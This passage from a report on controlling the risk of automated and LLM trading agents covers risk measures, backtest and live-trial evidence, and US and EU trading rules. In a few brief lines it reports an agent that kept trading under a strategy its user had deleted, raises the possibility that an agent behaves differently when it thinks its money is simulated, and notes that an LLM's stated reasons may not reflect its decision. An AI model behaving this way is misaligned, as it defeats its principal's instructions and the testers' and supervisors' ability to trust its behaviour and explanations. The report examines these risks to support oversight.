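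Kelly's rule, taken literally, would forbid almost any business, because every firm has some chance, however small, of losing everything. A firm therefore needs a way to measure rare losses and decide which ones it will tolerate.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The best-known measure is value at risk. A firm's 99% value at risk over a year is the loss it should exceed in no more than one year out of a hundred. Banks have long used it because it summarizes the risk of a complicated set of positions in one number.

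Suppose that better testing has halved the chance of a malfunction in the example to 0.5% a year, and that the system loses money only in years with a malfunction. In 99.5% of years there is no loss, so the 99% value at risk is zero. It would still be zero if the malfunction cost $10 billion or $100 billion, because the measure is the loss at the threshold of the worst 1% of years and does not reflect the size of losses beyond that threshold.

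Official value-at-risk figures can miss losses from malfunctions. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international standard for bank capital, defines value at risk in terms of losses from market movements. Software that buys the wrong shares is a different kind of risk, so a firm that wants to include it has to calculate value at risk for all its losses.

A firm's combined value at risk can also exceed the sum of the values at risk of its separate systems. If the firm runs three independent copies of the system, the chance that at least one malfunctions in a given year is about 1.5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the combined value at risk is $1 billion, even though each system has a value at risk of zero. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. One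 is that the combined risk of two portfolios should never exceed the sum of their separate risks, and value at risk lacks this property.

Expected shortfall reflects the size of a rare loss. It is the average loss over the worst cases, here the worst 1% of years. The system loses $1 billion to a malfunction in half of those years and nothing in the other half, so the 99% expected shortfall is $500 million. If the malfunction cost $10 billion, the expected shortfall would be $5 billion.

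After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gave as one reason that value at risk had encouraged banks to take on tail risk. A trading desk could earn a steady income by taking on the risk of rare losses that the measure left out. Under the current rules, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes, banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall every day, as the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

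Expected shortfall is a better measure but can still mislead. In the example, the system malfunctions in a fifth of the worst 2.5% of years and loses $1 billion each time, so its expected shortfall over those years is only $200 million. A firm with $400 million might find that figure reassuring, even though a single malfunction would bankrupt it.

Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, raised a different objection in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*. He argued that a bank can't properly check its expected shortfall against what later happens. Value at risk is easier to check because the bank can count how often its losses exceed the figure. But neither measure can be usefully checked for rare malfunctions. A malfunction with a 0.5% chance of occurring each year happens once in 200 years on average, and no trading system runs unchanged for that long.

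### How a board sets its risk appetite

A board has to turn this into rules its staff can follow. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from an international body that coordinates financial regulation, defines three terms. Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can take before it breaks its capital requirements, runs short of cash or fails in its obligations to customers and creditors. Risk appetite is the part of that capacity the firm is willing to use. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk.

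Suppose the firm in the example has $400 million of capital and must hold at least $250 million. Its capacity for loss is then $150 million, assuming it has enough cash. The board might accept malfunction losses of up to $100 million in a year and up to $60 million from any one system. With the control, the system fits within these limits and leaves room for another like it. Without the control, it exceeds them whether the chance of a malfunction is 1% or one in a million.

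The board could have limited the expected loss instead, for example to $10 million a year. That limit would have allowed the uncontrolled system, because its expected loss was 1% of $1 billion, or exactly $10 million.

Under guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the board of directors approves a written statement of the firm's risk appetite, and the chief executive and the heads of risk and finance translate it into limits. The statement should combine numbers with plain descriptions of the risks the firm wants to avoid. Staff should use stress tests, which estimate what would happen in extreme cases, to identify events that could push the firm past its risk appetite or its capacity. The FSB also warns against simply copying other firms' limits or the regulatory minimum. The guidance is aimed mainly at the largest institutions, and others may apply it in proportion to their size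 and complexity.

A firm that keeps every possible loss within its capacity also settles the conflict between its owners and everyone else, because the owners then bear the whole loss. But shareholders elect the board, and in the example this policy costs them $1.5 million a year. A board that considers only shareholders' expected return will be tempted to set a looser limit, or to persuade itself that the malfunction can't happen.

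### When nobody knows the probability

The 1% chance in the example is made up, and a real firm with a new kind of system would have little more evidence for its own estimate. Trout, writing about AI and insurance, remarks that a rare risk from a new technology is effectively one whose probability is very uncertain and will stay so for some time. A few years without a malfunction are little help in estimating the probability of an event that might happen once in a century, and an LLM trading agent may run on a different model by next year, which would make its earlier record less relevant.

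According to the research Trout reviews, people also handle very small probabilities badly, either rounding them down to zero or giving them far too much weight. Firms do this too, although older firms in industries that have already had a disaster tend to do better.

If the probability is a guess, the expected loss is a guess as well, and the whole calculation looks worthless. How much this matters depends on the size of the loss:

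| Yearly chance of a malfunction | Net without the control, all losses | Net without the control, owners' losses only | Net with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $39 million | $39.6 million | $34.95 million |
| 0.5% | $35 million | $38 million | $34.75 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $36 million | $34.5 million |
| 5% | −$10 million | $20 million | $32.5 million |
| 10% | −$60 million | $0 | $30 million |

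Without the control, the firm can't tell whether the system is a good business or a terrible one, because it doesn't know how likely a malfunction is. The control makes that probability matter much less by limiting the loss. The net stays between $30 million and $35 million over the whole range, and the system makes money on average unless the yearly chance of a malfunction is above 70%.

This reasoning has some theoretical support. Artzner and colleagues showed that any risk measure with the four properties they proposed amounts to choosing a set of scenarios and taking the largest average loss among them. In the simplest version, the firm assumes the malfunction will happen and asks whether it would survive.

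A sceptic can reply that this reasoning still depends on a probability, even if it doesn't state one. Counting all losses, the control is worth $5 million only if the chance of a malfunction is above about 0.53%. At 0.1%, the firm gives up about $4 million a year, on average, for protection against something that will probably never happen. If it paid that much to guard against every imaginable disaster, it would soon have no profit left. It therefore has to choose which scenarios to guard against, and that requires judging how likely they are.

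But the judgment can be rough. The firm only has to decide whether a malfunction is plausible enough to plan for, and Knight's $460 million loss makes a runaway trading system hard to dismiss. The firm can then spend its money on scenarios where the loss would be more than it can absorb and can be capped cheaply.

Suppose the control fails in one malfunction out of ten and the firm then loses the full $1 billion. The expected loss rises from $0.5 million to $1.45 million a year, and the expected yearly net is still $33.55 million. The chance of ruin over ten years is about 1%, compared with 9.6% without the control. Even if the control failed almost half the time, it would prevent more in expected losses than it costs.

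These figures assume that whatever breaks the trading system doesn't also make the control more likely to fail, so the two should share as little code and data as possible. If the control is separate, the firm still has to estimate how often it will fail, but the control is a simple program with one job, and engineers can test it by triggering it on purpose as often as they like.

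## What tests and live trials can show about profit and failure

The firm in the example knew that its system earned $40 million a year and had a 1% chance of malfunctioning. A real firm has to estimate both figures. It can run the system on old data, try it on a live market with a little money, or deliberately try to make it fail.

### Backtests

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Most strategies start with a backtest because it takes hours instead of years, but the result usually overstates what the strategy will earn in live trading.

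One reason is that firms select the strategies that look best in backtests. Suppose a firm backtests 20 worthless strategies, each with an independent 5% chance of looking profitable by luck. The chance that at least one looks profitable is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and the firm will want to use that one. Adjusting a single strategy until it fits the past has the same effect. The usual remedy is to choose the strategy on earlier data and judge it once on later data. Of the 80 studies in which Xia and colleagues could follow an agent's trades through to their results, 50 reported a split of this kind. Guarding against survivorship bias was reported in 48. This bias arises when researchers test on today's list of companies, which leaves out those that went bankrupt.

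With an LLM, even the later data may not be a valid test, because the model's training data may cover that period. *Profit Mirage*, which Sury summarises in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, measured this effect. LLM strategies showed returns of up to thousands of percent on historical data. When the researchers moved the test period past the model's training cutoff, the best agents lost at least half their performance, and many had no measurable profit left. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a similar problem with web search. During a backtest, an agent may retrieve a page that was updated after the simulated trading date.

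*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test for the first leak. It models a contaminated forecast as an uncontaminated one plus γ × *L* × ε. Here ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted at the time. *L* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model learned about that company and period in training. The test estimates *L* from the probability the model gives to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". The coefficient γ is the model's general tendency to use what it remembers. If γ is above zero, the forecasts are better where the model remembers more, so part of the skill measured in the backtest is memory.

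Researchers can also hide details that the model might remember. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test in which a Tsinghua University team removed all information identifying the companies from data on Chinese stocks, then had several models trade those stocks from the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the market index gained 36.9%. A firm that chose Qwen after seeing these figures would face the selection problem again.

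Backtests also tend to leave out costs. Every trade costs a fee and part of the spread, and often slippage, which is the gap between the price in the data and the price the trader gets. If an agent buys and sells with its whole account once a day and each round trip costs 0.1%, it pays about a quarter of its capital over 250 trading days. Only 47 of the 80 studies explicitly stated their trading costs. Backtests also treat past prices as fixed, although a large trader would have changed them, as Knight did.

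### Live trials of LLM trading agents

In a live market trial, a model cannot rely on memorized prices, because they did not exist when it was trained. Three research groups have published unusually detailed results from such trials.

In Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with leverage. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that all six had the same instructions and saw only numerical market data. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and later let them pick their own bets on a similar exchange, Polymarket. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues,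 2026) describes two much larger groups of agents. In DX Terminal Pro, users put their own money into agents that traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative crypto tokens. In its successor, DXAP, agents traded perpetual futures at live prices, mostly with pretend money.

| Trial | Length | Capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | 17 days, October–November 2025 | $10,000 of real money per model | From +22.3% to a loss of more than 62%; four of six models lost money |
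| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days, January–March 2026 | $10,000 of real money per model | From −16.0% to −30.8%; all six lost money |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | Four weeks, February–March 2026 | Real money | From 0% to −2.7%; the 0% model never traded |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days, February–March 2026 | 4,984 ETH (a cryptocurrency) in 3,505 accounts | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
| DXAP | June–August 2026 | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account | Combined loss of $217,000 by July 26 |

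The Alpha Arena figures come from Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Nof1 warned that early successes in the contest might be luck. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, tested this by simulating a trader who bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar leverage. When the two leading models had more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random runs had done as well as the top model. The contest had six entrants, and six independent random traders would produce at least one result that good about 47% of the time. By the end, the models had lost most of their gains, and none had done better than random trading.

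Rankings also change from one trial to the next. Only Qwen and DeepSeek made money in Alpha Arena. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a six-week trial in which a later version of DeepSeek lost 15.1%, more than any other model. In Prediction Arena, the model that led after the first month was up 15.5% on February 6. On February 11 it lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets lost at the same time, and it finished down 20%.

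Barton and colleagues had enough agents to measure luck directly, by running identical ones on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 while the second made $21. In another, one made $9 and the other lost $75. They write that most differences people try to detect between agents are smaller than these gaps. Trades opened on the same day also rise and fall with the same market, so treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, 6,400 trades contained only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. After correcting for this, they found no reliable profit in any group of agents, whether sorted by strategy, prompt or starting date.

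Some live tests, however, have reported profits. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which tested LLM agents on stocks and cryptocurrencies, concludes that they can trade profitably and often beat buying and holding, but no model or agent consistently outperformed the others across assets. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a profit of $53.92 from 20 live predictions on Polymarket. One lucky bet could account for all of it, since $13.50 spent on contracts at 20 cents each earns a profit of $54 if the event happens.

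None of these trials therefore shows whether an agent that made money was skilled at trading or lucky. The losses are more informative, especially on Kalshi, where six models made 2,916 trades and all finished with much less money than they started with. But 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so the trial mainly shows that these models were bad at betting on temperatures and snowfall.

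A longer trial would help, but it would have to be much longer. Let *S* be a strategy's average yearly profit divided by the standard deviation of that profit, which measures how much it typically varies. (Traders call this the Sharpe ratio, after subtracting what the money would have earned in a safe investment.) To tell the average from zero with roughly 95% confidence takes about

(2 ÷ *S*)² years

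A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years of results, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. A 57-day trial is enough only if the ratio is about 5. A market maker that earns a tiny spread on thousands of trades a day may reach that ratio, and its developer can then measure its ordinary profit within months. An agent that makes a few large bets a week almost certainly can't, and its developer may replace the model several times within four years. Short trials are also limited evidence that agents lose money, and the losses of early 2026 are weak evidence about newer models, since developers have since released stronger ones than most of those tested. In May 2026, Nof1's founder still told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that giving an LLM money and letting it trade on its own was "not a thing yet".

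Even an accurate figure for ordinary profit leaves out rare losses, and most ten-year records of the system in the example would contain none.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run for *n* days without a malfunction, and each day carried the same independent chance *p* of one. The probability of so clean a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

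*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

which is why they call this the rule of three. After 250 trading days, or about a year, a firm can rule out, at 95% confidence, only daily rates above about 1.2%. That is a very weak assurance, because a system with a rate of 1.2% would malfunction three times a year. To bring the limit down to the 1% *a year* in the example, the firm would need about 300 clean years. If it had seen a single malfunction in its 250 days, the limit would be about 1.9% a day.

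Running 300 copies of a system for one year gives a firm 300 years of experience only if the copies fail independently, and copies of the same software usually don't. All the agents in DX Terminal Pro ran on one model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour on March 1. If that purchase had been a malfunction, it would have been a single failure affecting 1,544 accounts.

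Trading days are also not independent. The misplaced counter in Knight's router did no harm for seven years, or about 1,750 trading days. By the rule of three, that record would have put the daily chance of a runaway below 0.2%. Then Knight reused the flag, which made a runaway practically certain on the first morning of the new program. The earlier record came entirely from days before that change, and a year of calm trading is weak evidence about a crash for the same reason.

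LLM agents keep notes, so what they do one day also depends on what they wrote on earlier days. Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. An error like this can repeat every day until someone notices it, and an agent with a clean record may have a bad note that it has not used yet. The 1.2% limit therefore applies only to another year like the last one, with the same software and the same kind of market.

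### Tests that European firms must run

Waiting for malfunctions takes too long, so firms try to provoke them in tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to test a trading algorithm before they deploy it and after each substantial update, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must establish that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. It must run these tests in an environment separate from its live trading systems.

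A conformance test checks that the algorithm handles a particular exchange's data properly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching system as intended. A stress test checks whether a firm's systems can cope with heavy loads. At least once a year, the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months, then at twice its highest trading volume over the same period.

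Neither test would have caught Knight's fault. The orders from the eighth server were valid, so the exchanges accepted them, and the router had no trouble with the volume. A test for unintended behaviour might have missed it too, because the new code would have worked in the test environment. The fault was a difference between one live server and the other seven. The provision on changes to live systems is more relevant, because nobody at Knight checked the technician's work. It requires a designated person to review each material change beforehand, and the firm to record who made it, who approved it and when.

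### When a system has changed enough to test again

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision logic, a new market, a different data supplier, a changed risk threshold and the retraining of a machine learning component. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

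For instance, a firm might recalibrate an algorithm every week and retest it only if a recalibration changes the size of its positions by more than 5%. If each recalibration increases the size by 3%, none triggers a retest, but after 26 weeks the positions are about 2.2 times as large as in the last test (1.03^26). The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested instead of with last week's. The total change then passes 5% in the second week and triggers a retest.

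This requires a measure of how much the system has changed, which is harder to find for an LLM agent than for an algorithm with a few numerical settings. Nof1 reports that its models were "highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes". If so, changing one word of a prompt may alter the agent's behaviour, which would make it a material change under ESMA's definition, although ESMA's examples don't include prompts. An agent that writes its own notes also changes a little every day. Switching to a new model is clearly a material change, but it can be hard to spot. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* notes that companies with closed models often disclose little about their system prompts or later updates, so a model's behaviour may change without any action by its customers.

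A firm could give the old and new versions the same market situations and compare their orders. But an LLM may not give the same answer twice. Barton and colleagues gave several models each of 280 situations three times and required them to make a trade. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. The firm therefore has to first measure how much an unchanged version's orders vary between runs, then compare how often each version does something, such as placing an order larger than its instructions allow.

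The rule of three is more useful for simulated decisions than it was for trading days. If 3,000 simulated decisions produce no forbidden order, the firm can rule out rates above about one in a thousand for situations like those it tested. Each run can start from a fresh copy of the agent, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the next. In a separate comparison by Barton and colleagues, one Qwen model worked through 416 situations for $8.25 and Claude Fable 5 for $203.61. At those prices, 3,000 decisions would cost about $60 or $1,500, and a firm could afford to repeat the test after every change of prompt. One in a thousand is still a high rate for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day. The testers also have to think of the right situations. For example, the people who tried Yue's email agent on a small inbox would have needed to think of testing it on a large one.

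The simulation may also affect the result, because an agent that believes its money is pretend may take more or less risk than it would with real money. A firm should at least keep any mention of a test out of the prompt. It should also check whether an agent moved from a simulated account to a real one still treats the money as pretend.

### Starting small

A firm can test the system in real conditions while keeping losses bearable by releasing it in stages, with little capital at first and more as its record grows. The European regulation requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of assets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm can set these limits low for the first stage and raise them later.

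The rule of three indicates how fast. Suppose the firm will accept an expected loss from malfunctions of at most $20,000 a day, or $5 million a year, and uses the highest rate that its record doesn't rule out:

largest acceptable loss per malfunction = $20,000 × *n* ÷ 3

After 150 trading days without a malfunction, the firm can risk $1 million per malfunction, and after 300 days, $2 million. Reaching $50 million, the worst loss in the example with the control, would take 7,500 trading days, or 30 years. No firm will wait that long, so raising the limits faster requires evidence beyond the trading record, such as tests of the control itself. Raising the limits also changes the risk thresholds, which ESMA lists as a reason to retest.

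Staged release can expose frequent faults while little money is at risk. If a system malfunctions on one day in twenty, 60 days of trading will reveal the fault about 95% of the time. Staged release shows much less about how the system will perform at full size. Zhang and colleagues note that their agents' positions were too small to move prices. Suppose a strategy gains 0.3% per trade before costs, and its own orders move the price against it by 0.05% at trial size, leaving a gain of 0.25%. If that effect grows with the square root of the order's size, an order 100 times as large moves the price by 0.5%, and the same software loses 0.2% per trade. A malfunction also costs the firm more at full size, because closing a larger position moves the price further.

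The stages must also include the activity that could go wrong. Knight released its new code in stages too, over the last days of July 2012, but the retail program did not open until August 1. No customer's order for the program could reach the eighth server before then, so the staged release did not test how that server would handle one.

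## What regulators require and how they weigh the risk to others

In the running example, the firm's owners can be better off without the control because other people bear part of the loss. Customers can lose money they entrusted to the firm, counterparties can go unpaid, and other traders can trade at prices that a runaway system has distorted. Regulators have to decide how much of this harm to accept in return for cheaper and faster trading.

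Some regulators set numerical limits on risk. Those who certify airliners expect a system failure that would bring down the aircraft to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Financial law sets no such limit for trading malfunctions. American rules require controls that are "reasonably designed", and European rules require controls that suit the nature, scale and complexity of the business. Each firm decides what that means for its own systems, and a supervisor may later disagree.

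American courts have a test of reasonable care from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The test counts losses to everyone. The control in the example costs $5 million a year and cuts the expected loss by $9.5 million, so a firm without it would fail the test. The SEC's trading rule contains no such formula, and applying one would require knowing the probability of harm, which nobody does.

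Whether a firm meets a standard of reasonable design also depends on the quality of its controls, regardless of how much money it loses.

### The American market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011, applies to every broker that can send orders directly to an American securities exchange or to an alternative trading system, a trading venue regulated more lightly than an exchange. It covers orders from the broker's own traders, from customers and from software.

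The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) because some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without checking the orders. By one estimate, this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. If those positions lost 6.9%, as Knight's did, the loss would be about $50 million.

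Under paragraph (b), the broker has a general duty to set up, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of its market access. Later paragraphs specify what these controls and procedures must include.

Under paragraph (c)(1)(i), the broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The systems check each order before sending it and count orders already sent as well as completed trades, because a fast trading system can commit a firm to far more than it has bought so far. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, so the broker may count an unfilled order at less than its full value if it has a reasonable model of how often such orders trade. A broker can also divide a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it can't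 then move the unused part from one exchange to another.

The rule lets the broker decide how high to set the limits, which are the closest thing in the rule to a tolerable loss. The SEC expects the broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, write down its reasons, and adjust the limit when circumstances change.

Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) also requires the broker to block apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, whether singly or over a short period. The SEC's example of a typing error is an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Some firms objected that duplicates are hard to recognise, since a customer may have good reason to send the same order many times. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to take each customer's habits into account. Knight violated this provision, among others, in 2012.

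Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal compliance. The broker must block orders that the customer isn't allowed to place, keep unauthorised people out of its trading systems, and make sure surveillance staff immediately receive a report of each trade.

Paragraph (d) puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control. A broker can buy the software from a vendor, but it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer runs its own checks. It may hand some of the checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. This may be the most useful paragraph in the rule for LLM agents, because an agent that has lost or misread its instructions is still bound by a limit that neither it nor its owner can change.

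Paragraph (e) requires a review of the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the review took place and that the controls comply with the rule. One firm complained that few chief executives are specialists in computerised controls, and that brokers would have to hire consultants for $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC replied that it had allowed for specialists, who would do 30 of the 35 hours it budgeted for the initial legal and compliance work. The chief executive would do the other five. Certification gives one named person a reason to ask questions, but five hours is probably too short for anyone to find a fault like the one on Knight's eighth server.

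The rule protects the broker, its counterparties and the market much more than the customer. A Robinhood customer's agent could lose the whole account on ordinary stock purchases without any order exceeding a credit limit or looking like an error. The rule also covers only securities traded on exchanges and alternative trading systems, so it would not have applied to the tokens that Pash's agent gave away.

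### What the SEC expected the rule to cost and prevent

The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend $114.4 million to comply at first and $112.9 million a year after that, or a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. Firms that commented on the proposal gave much higher figures for the technology alone, from $500,000 a year to more than $2 million. The SEC kept its estimate, arguing that most brokers already had most of the controls, which lowered the average, and that the few with a lot to build would pay more.

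The SEC described the benefits of the checks as fewer mistaken trades, less danger to the financial system and more confidence among investors, but it did not estimate their dollar value. Its examples included September 30, 2008, when one firm's erroneous orders briefly sent Google's share price down by 93%. The SEC also conceded that the checks would slow orders down, might reduce trading, and would burden small brokers most, some of which might merge or leave the business. It concluded that the benefits justified these drawbacks.

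At a cost of $112.9 million a year, the rule roughly breaks even if it prevents one loss the size of Knight's about every four years. If every broker had to spend $1 million a year, the total would be nearly $1.4 billion, and the rule would have to prevent about three such losses a year. The true cost is probably much closer to $112.9 million, since the firms that complained had an interest in quoting high numbers and many brokers needed to add little.

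Knight's $460 million loss is an imperfect measure of the harm, however. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side, so the public as a whole lost less than Knight did. But the figure leaves out the harm a failure can do to people who never traded with the firm. A calculation like this one is also limited because the rule was already in force and didn't prevent Knight's loss.

### European law

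Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective controls suited to their business. These controls must ensure that the firm's systems are resilient, stay within appropriate limits and don't send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The details are in RTS 6, the 2017 regulation that also contains the conformance and stress tests.

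The law covers more software than this report calls "autonomous". ESMA (2026) explains in its February briefing that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must approve every order. Software that only points out an opportunity is exempt if a person then decides on the order.

RTS 6 requires a yearly self-assessment, whereas the American rule requires a certificate from the chief executive. ESMA wants firms to record whether they comply with each article of the regulation. The risk management function is primarily responsible for the document, and senior management must approve it. This process makes it harder to overlook a gap, as Knight did in its reviews. A firm can still describe a missing control as unnecessary, but it must explain why in writing.

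ESMA's briefing is non-binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why, but it probably carries more weight in practice than this suggests. ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they inspect and authorise firms, and the law firm CMS, in its note *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises clients to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA wrote the briefing after a 2024 review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices differed and were "not always robust".

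The briefing's rules on algorithms that a firm buys or rents matter especially for LLM trading agents, because few trading firms build their own language models. The firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. Its contract with the supplier must give it enough information to understand and test the algorithm, and it must be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent. The supplier can promise to meet technical requirements that the firm can't meet itself, but the firm still answers to the regulator if the supplier fails to meet them. A trading firm can easily arrange to switch off an agent that runs on someone else's model, but getting enough information about a closed model is harder.

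RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, though neither it nor MiFID II mentions AI. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms are responsible for adequately explaining how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't define "adequately". Most firms could meet this standard if a general account of the agent's inputs, instructions and limits is enough. It may be impossible to meet if a supervisor wants to know why the agent bought a particular stock on a particular morning, because the reasons an LLM agent writes out for a trade may not reflect what produced the decision.

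The EU's AI Act adds little to the rules on algorithmic trading. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which include software that assesses whether a person should get a loan but not AI used for algorithmic trading. Loan software therefore faces stricter rules under the Act than a system that trades billions of euros. This is because the Act mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while MiFID II already covers the danger to markets. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year, and that a trading system that deals directly with members of the public may have to tell them they are dealing with AI.

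### How capital requirements price a malfunction

Regulators can also make risk expensive. International bank rules require banks to hold capital against operational risk, which the Basel Committee defines as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from external events. This covers a faulty router as well as a theft. The capital's owners expect a return on it. If they expect 10% a year, having to hold another €100 million costs the bank about €10 million a year.

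An earlier version of these rules came close to naming a tolerable probability. Banks with approved models had to hold enough capital to cover their operational losses in 99.9% of years, or all but one year in a thousand. No bank has a thousand years of records, and different banks' models gave results that were hard to compare. The Basel Committee dropped the approach in 2017 in favour of a standard formula:

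capital = size component × loss multiplier

The size component is based on a measure of the bank's income. It is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The multiplier depends on the bank's own average yearly loss over the past ten years:

multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss ÷ size component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a bank has an income measure of €2 billion, which gives a size component of €270 million, and usually loses €18 million a year to operational failures. It then suffers one malfunction on top of its usual losses:

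| Malfunction in the past ten years | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €50 million | 1.08 | €291 million |
| €1 billion | 1.83 | €493 million |

At a 10% cost of capital, the €1 billion malfunction costs the bank a further €22 million a year until it drops out of the ten-year record, compared with about €2 million a year for the €50 million malfunction. A bank that expects to survive a malfunction therefore has an extra reason to keep it small.

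But the increase comes only after the loss, and a bankrupt firm doesn't pay it, so it would give the owners in the running example no reason to buy the control. Regulators may also set the multiplier at 1 for every bank, as the EU has done. The charge then depends only on the bank's size, not on how good its controls are.

The EU has separate capital rules for trading firms that aren't banks. They include an operational risk charge of 0.1% of the average daily value of a firm's share trades. A firm that trades €20 billion of shares a day would hold €20 million, a small fraction of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. This charge doesn't depend on the quality of the firm's controls either. Supervisors can order a firm to hold more if they find its controls weak, so the capital it must hold against a likely malfunction depends mostly on what they notice.

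### The dispute over new rules for AI agents

All these rules predate LLM trading agents, and regulators and politicians disagree about whether they are enough.

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that AI does not need an entirely new set of regulations. He says firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that a regulator that told them which models to use would lock them into today's technology. He acknowledges that opaque models make decisions harder to understand, and that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tool. As a precedent, he cites the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s. The agency first cleared them case by case, then wrote a dedicated framework once the market had matured. Atkins seems to object mainly to writing new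 rules early, since his own example ends with the SEC writing them.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, takes a similar position. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It adds that agents may need supervision designed for their particular type, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what an agent does and how to restrict it. FINRA doesn't say which of these suggestions a firm would need to follow to meet its existing duty to supervise.

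The market access rule is good evidence for this side. It was written years before LLMs existed, yet it applies to an agent's orders without amendment, because an order for a million shares is too large for a small account whatever produced it. Knight's loss came from a failure to follow the rule rather than from a gap in it. Rules about a specific technology can become outdated. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive software used by brokers and advisers, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, such as an app that steers customers towards trades that profit the broker, and would have had little bearing on an agent that misreads its instructions.

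The critics are more concerned with who is responsible. On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats sent Atkins a letter, which the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published, with 13 questions about the agents that customers connect to brokerage accounts. They asked, among other things:

- whether the SEC had approved such services or consulted the brokers and AI companies beforehand;
- whether it requires safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, trade approvals and logs;
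- whether a broker's duties change when the customer brings an outside agent;
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and what the developer is liable for;
- whether the SEC has studied herding, and agents that act on false information or prompt injections;
- whether it has enough legal authority or needs Congress to act.

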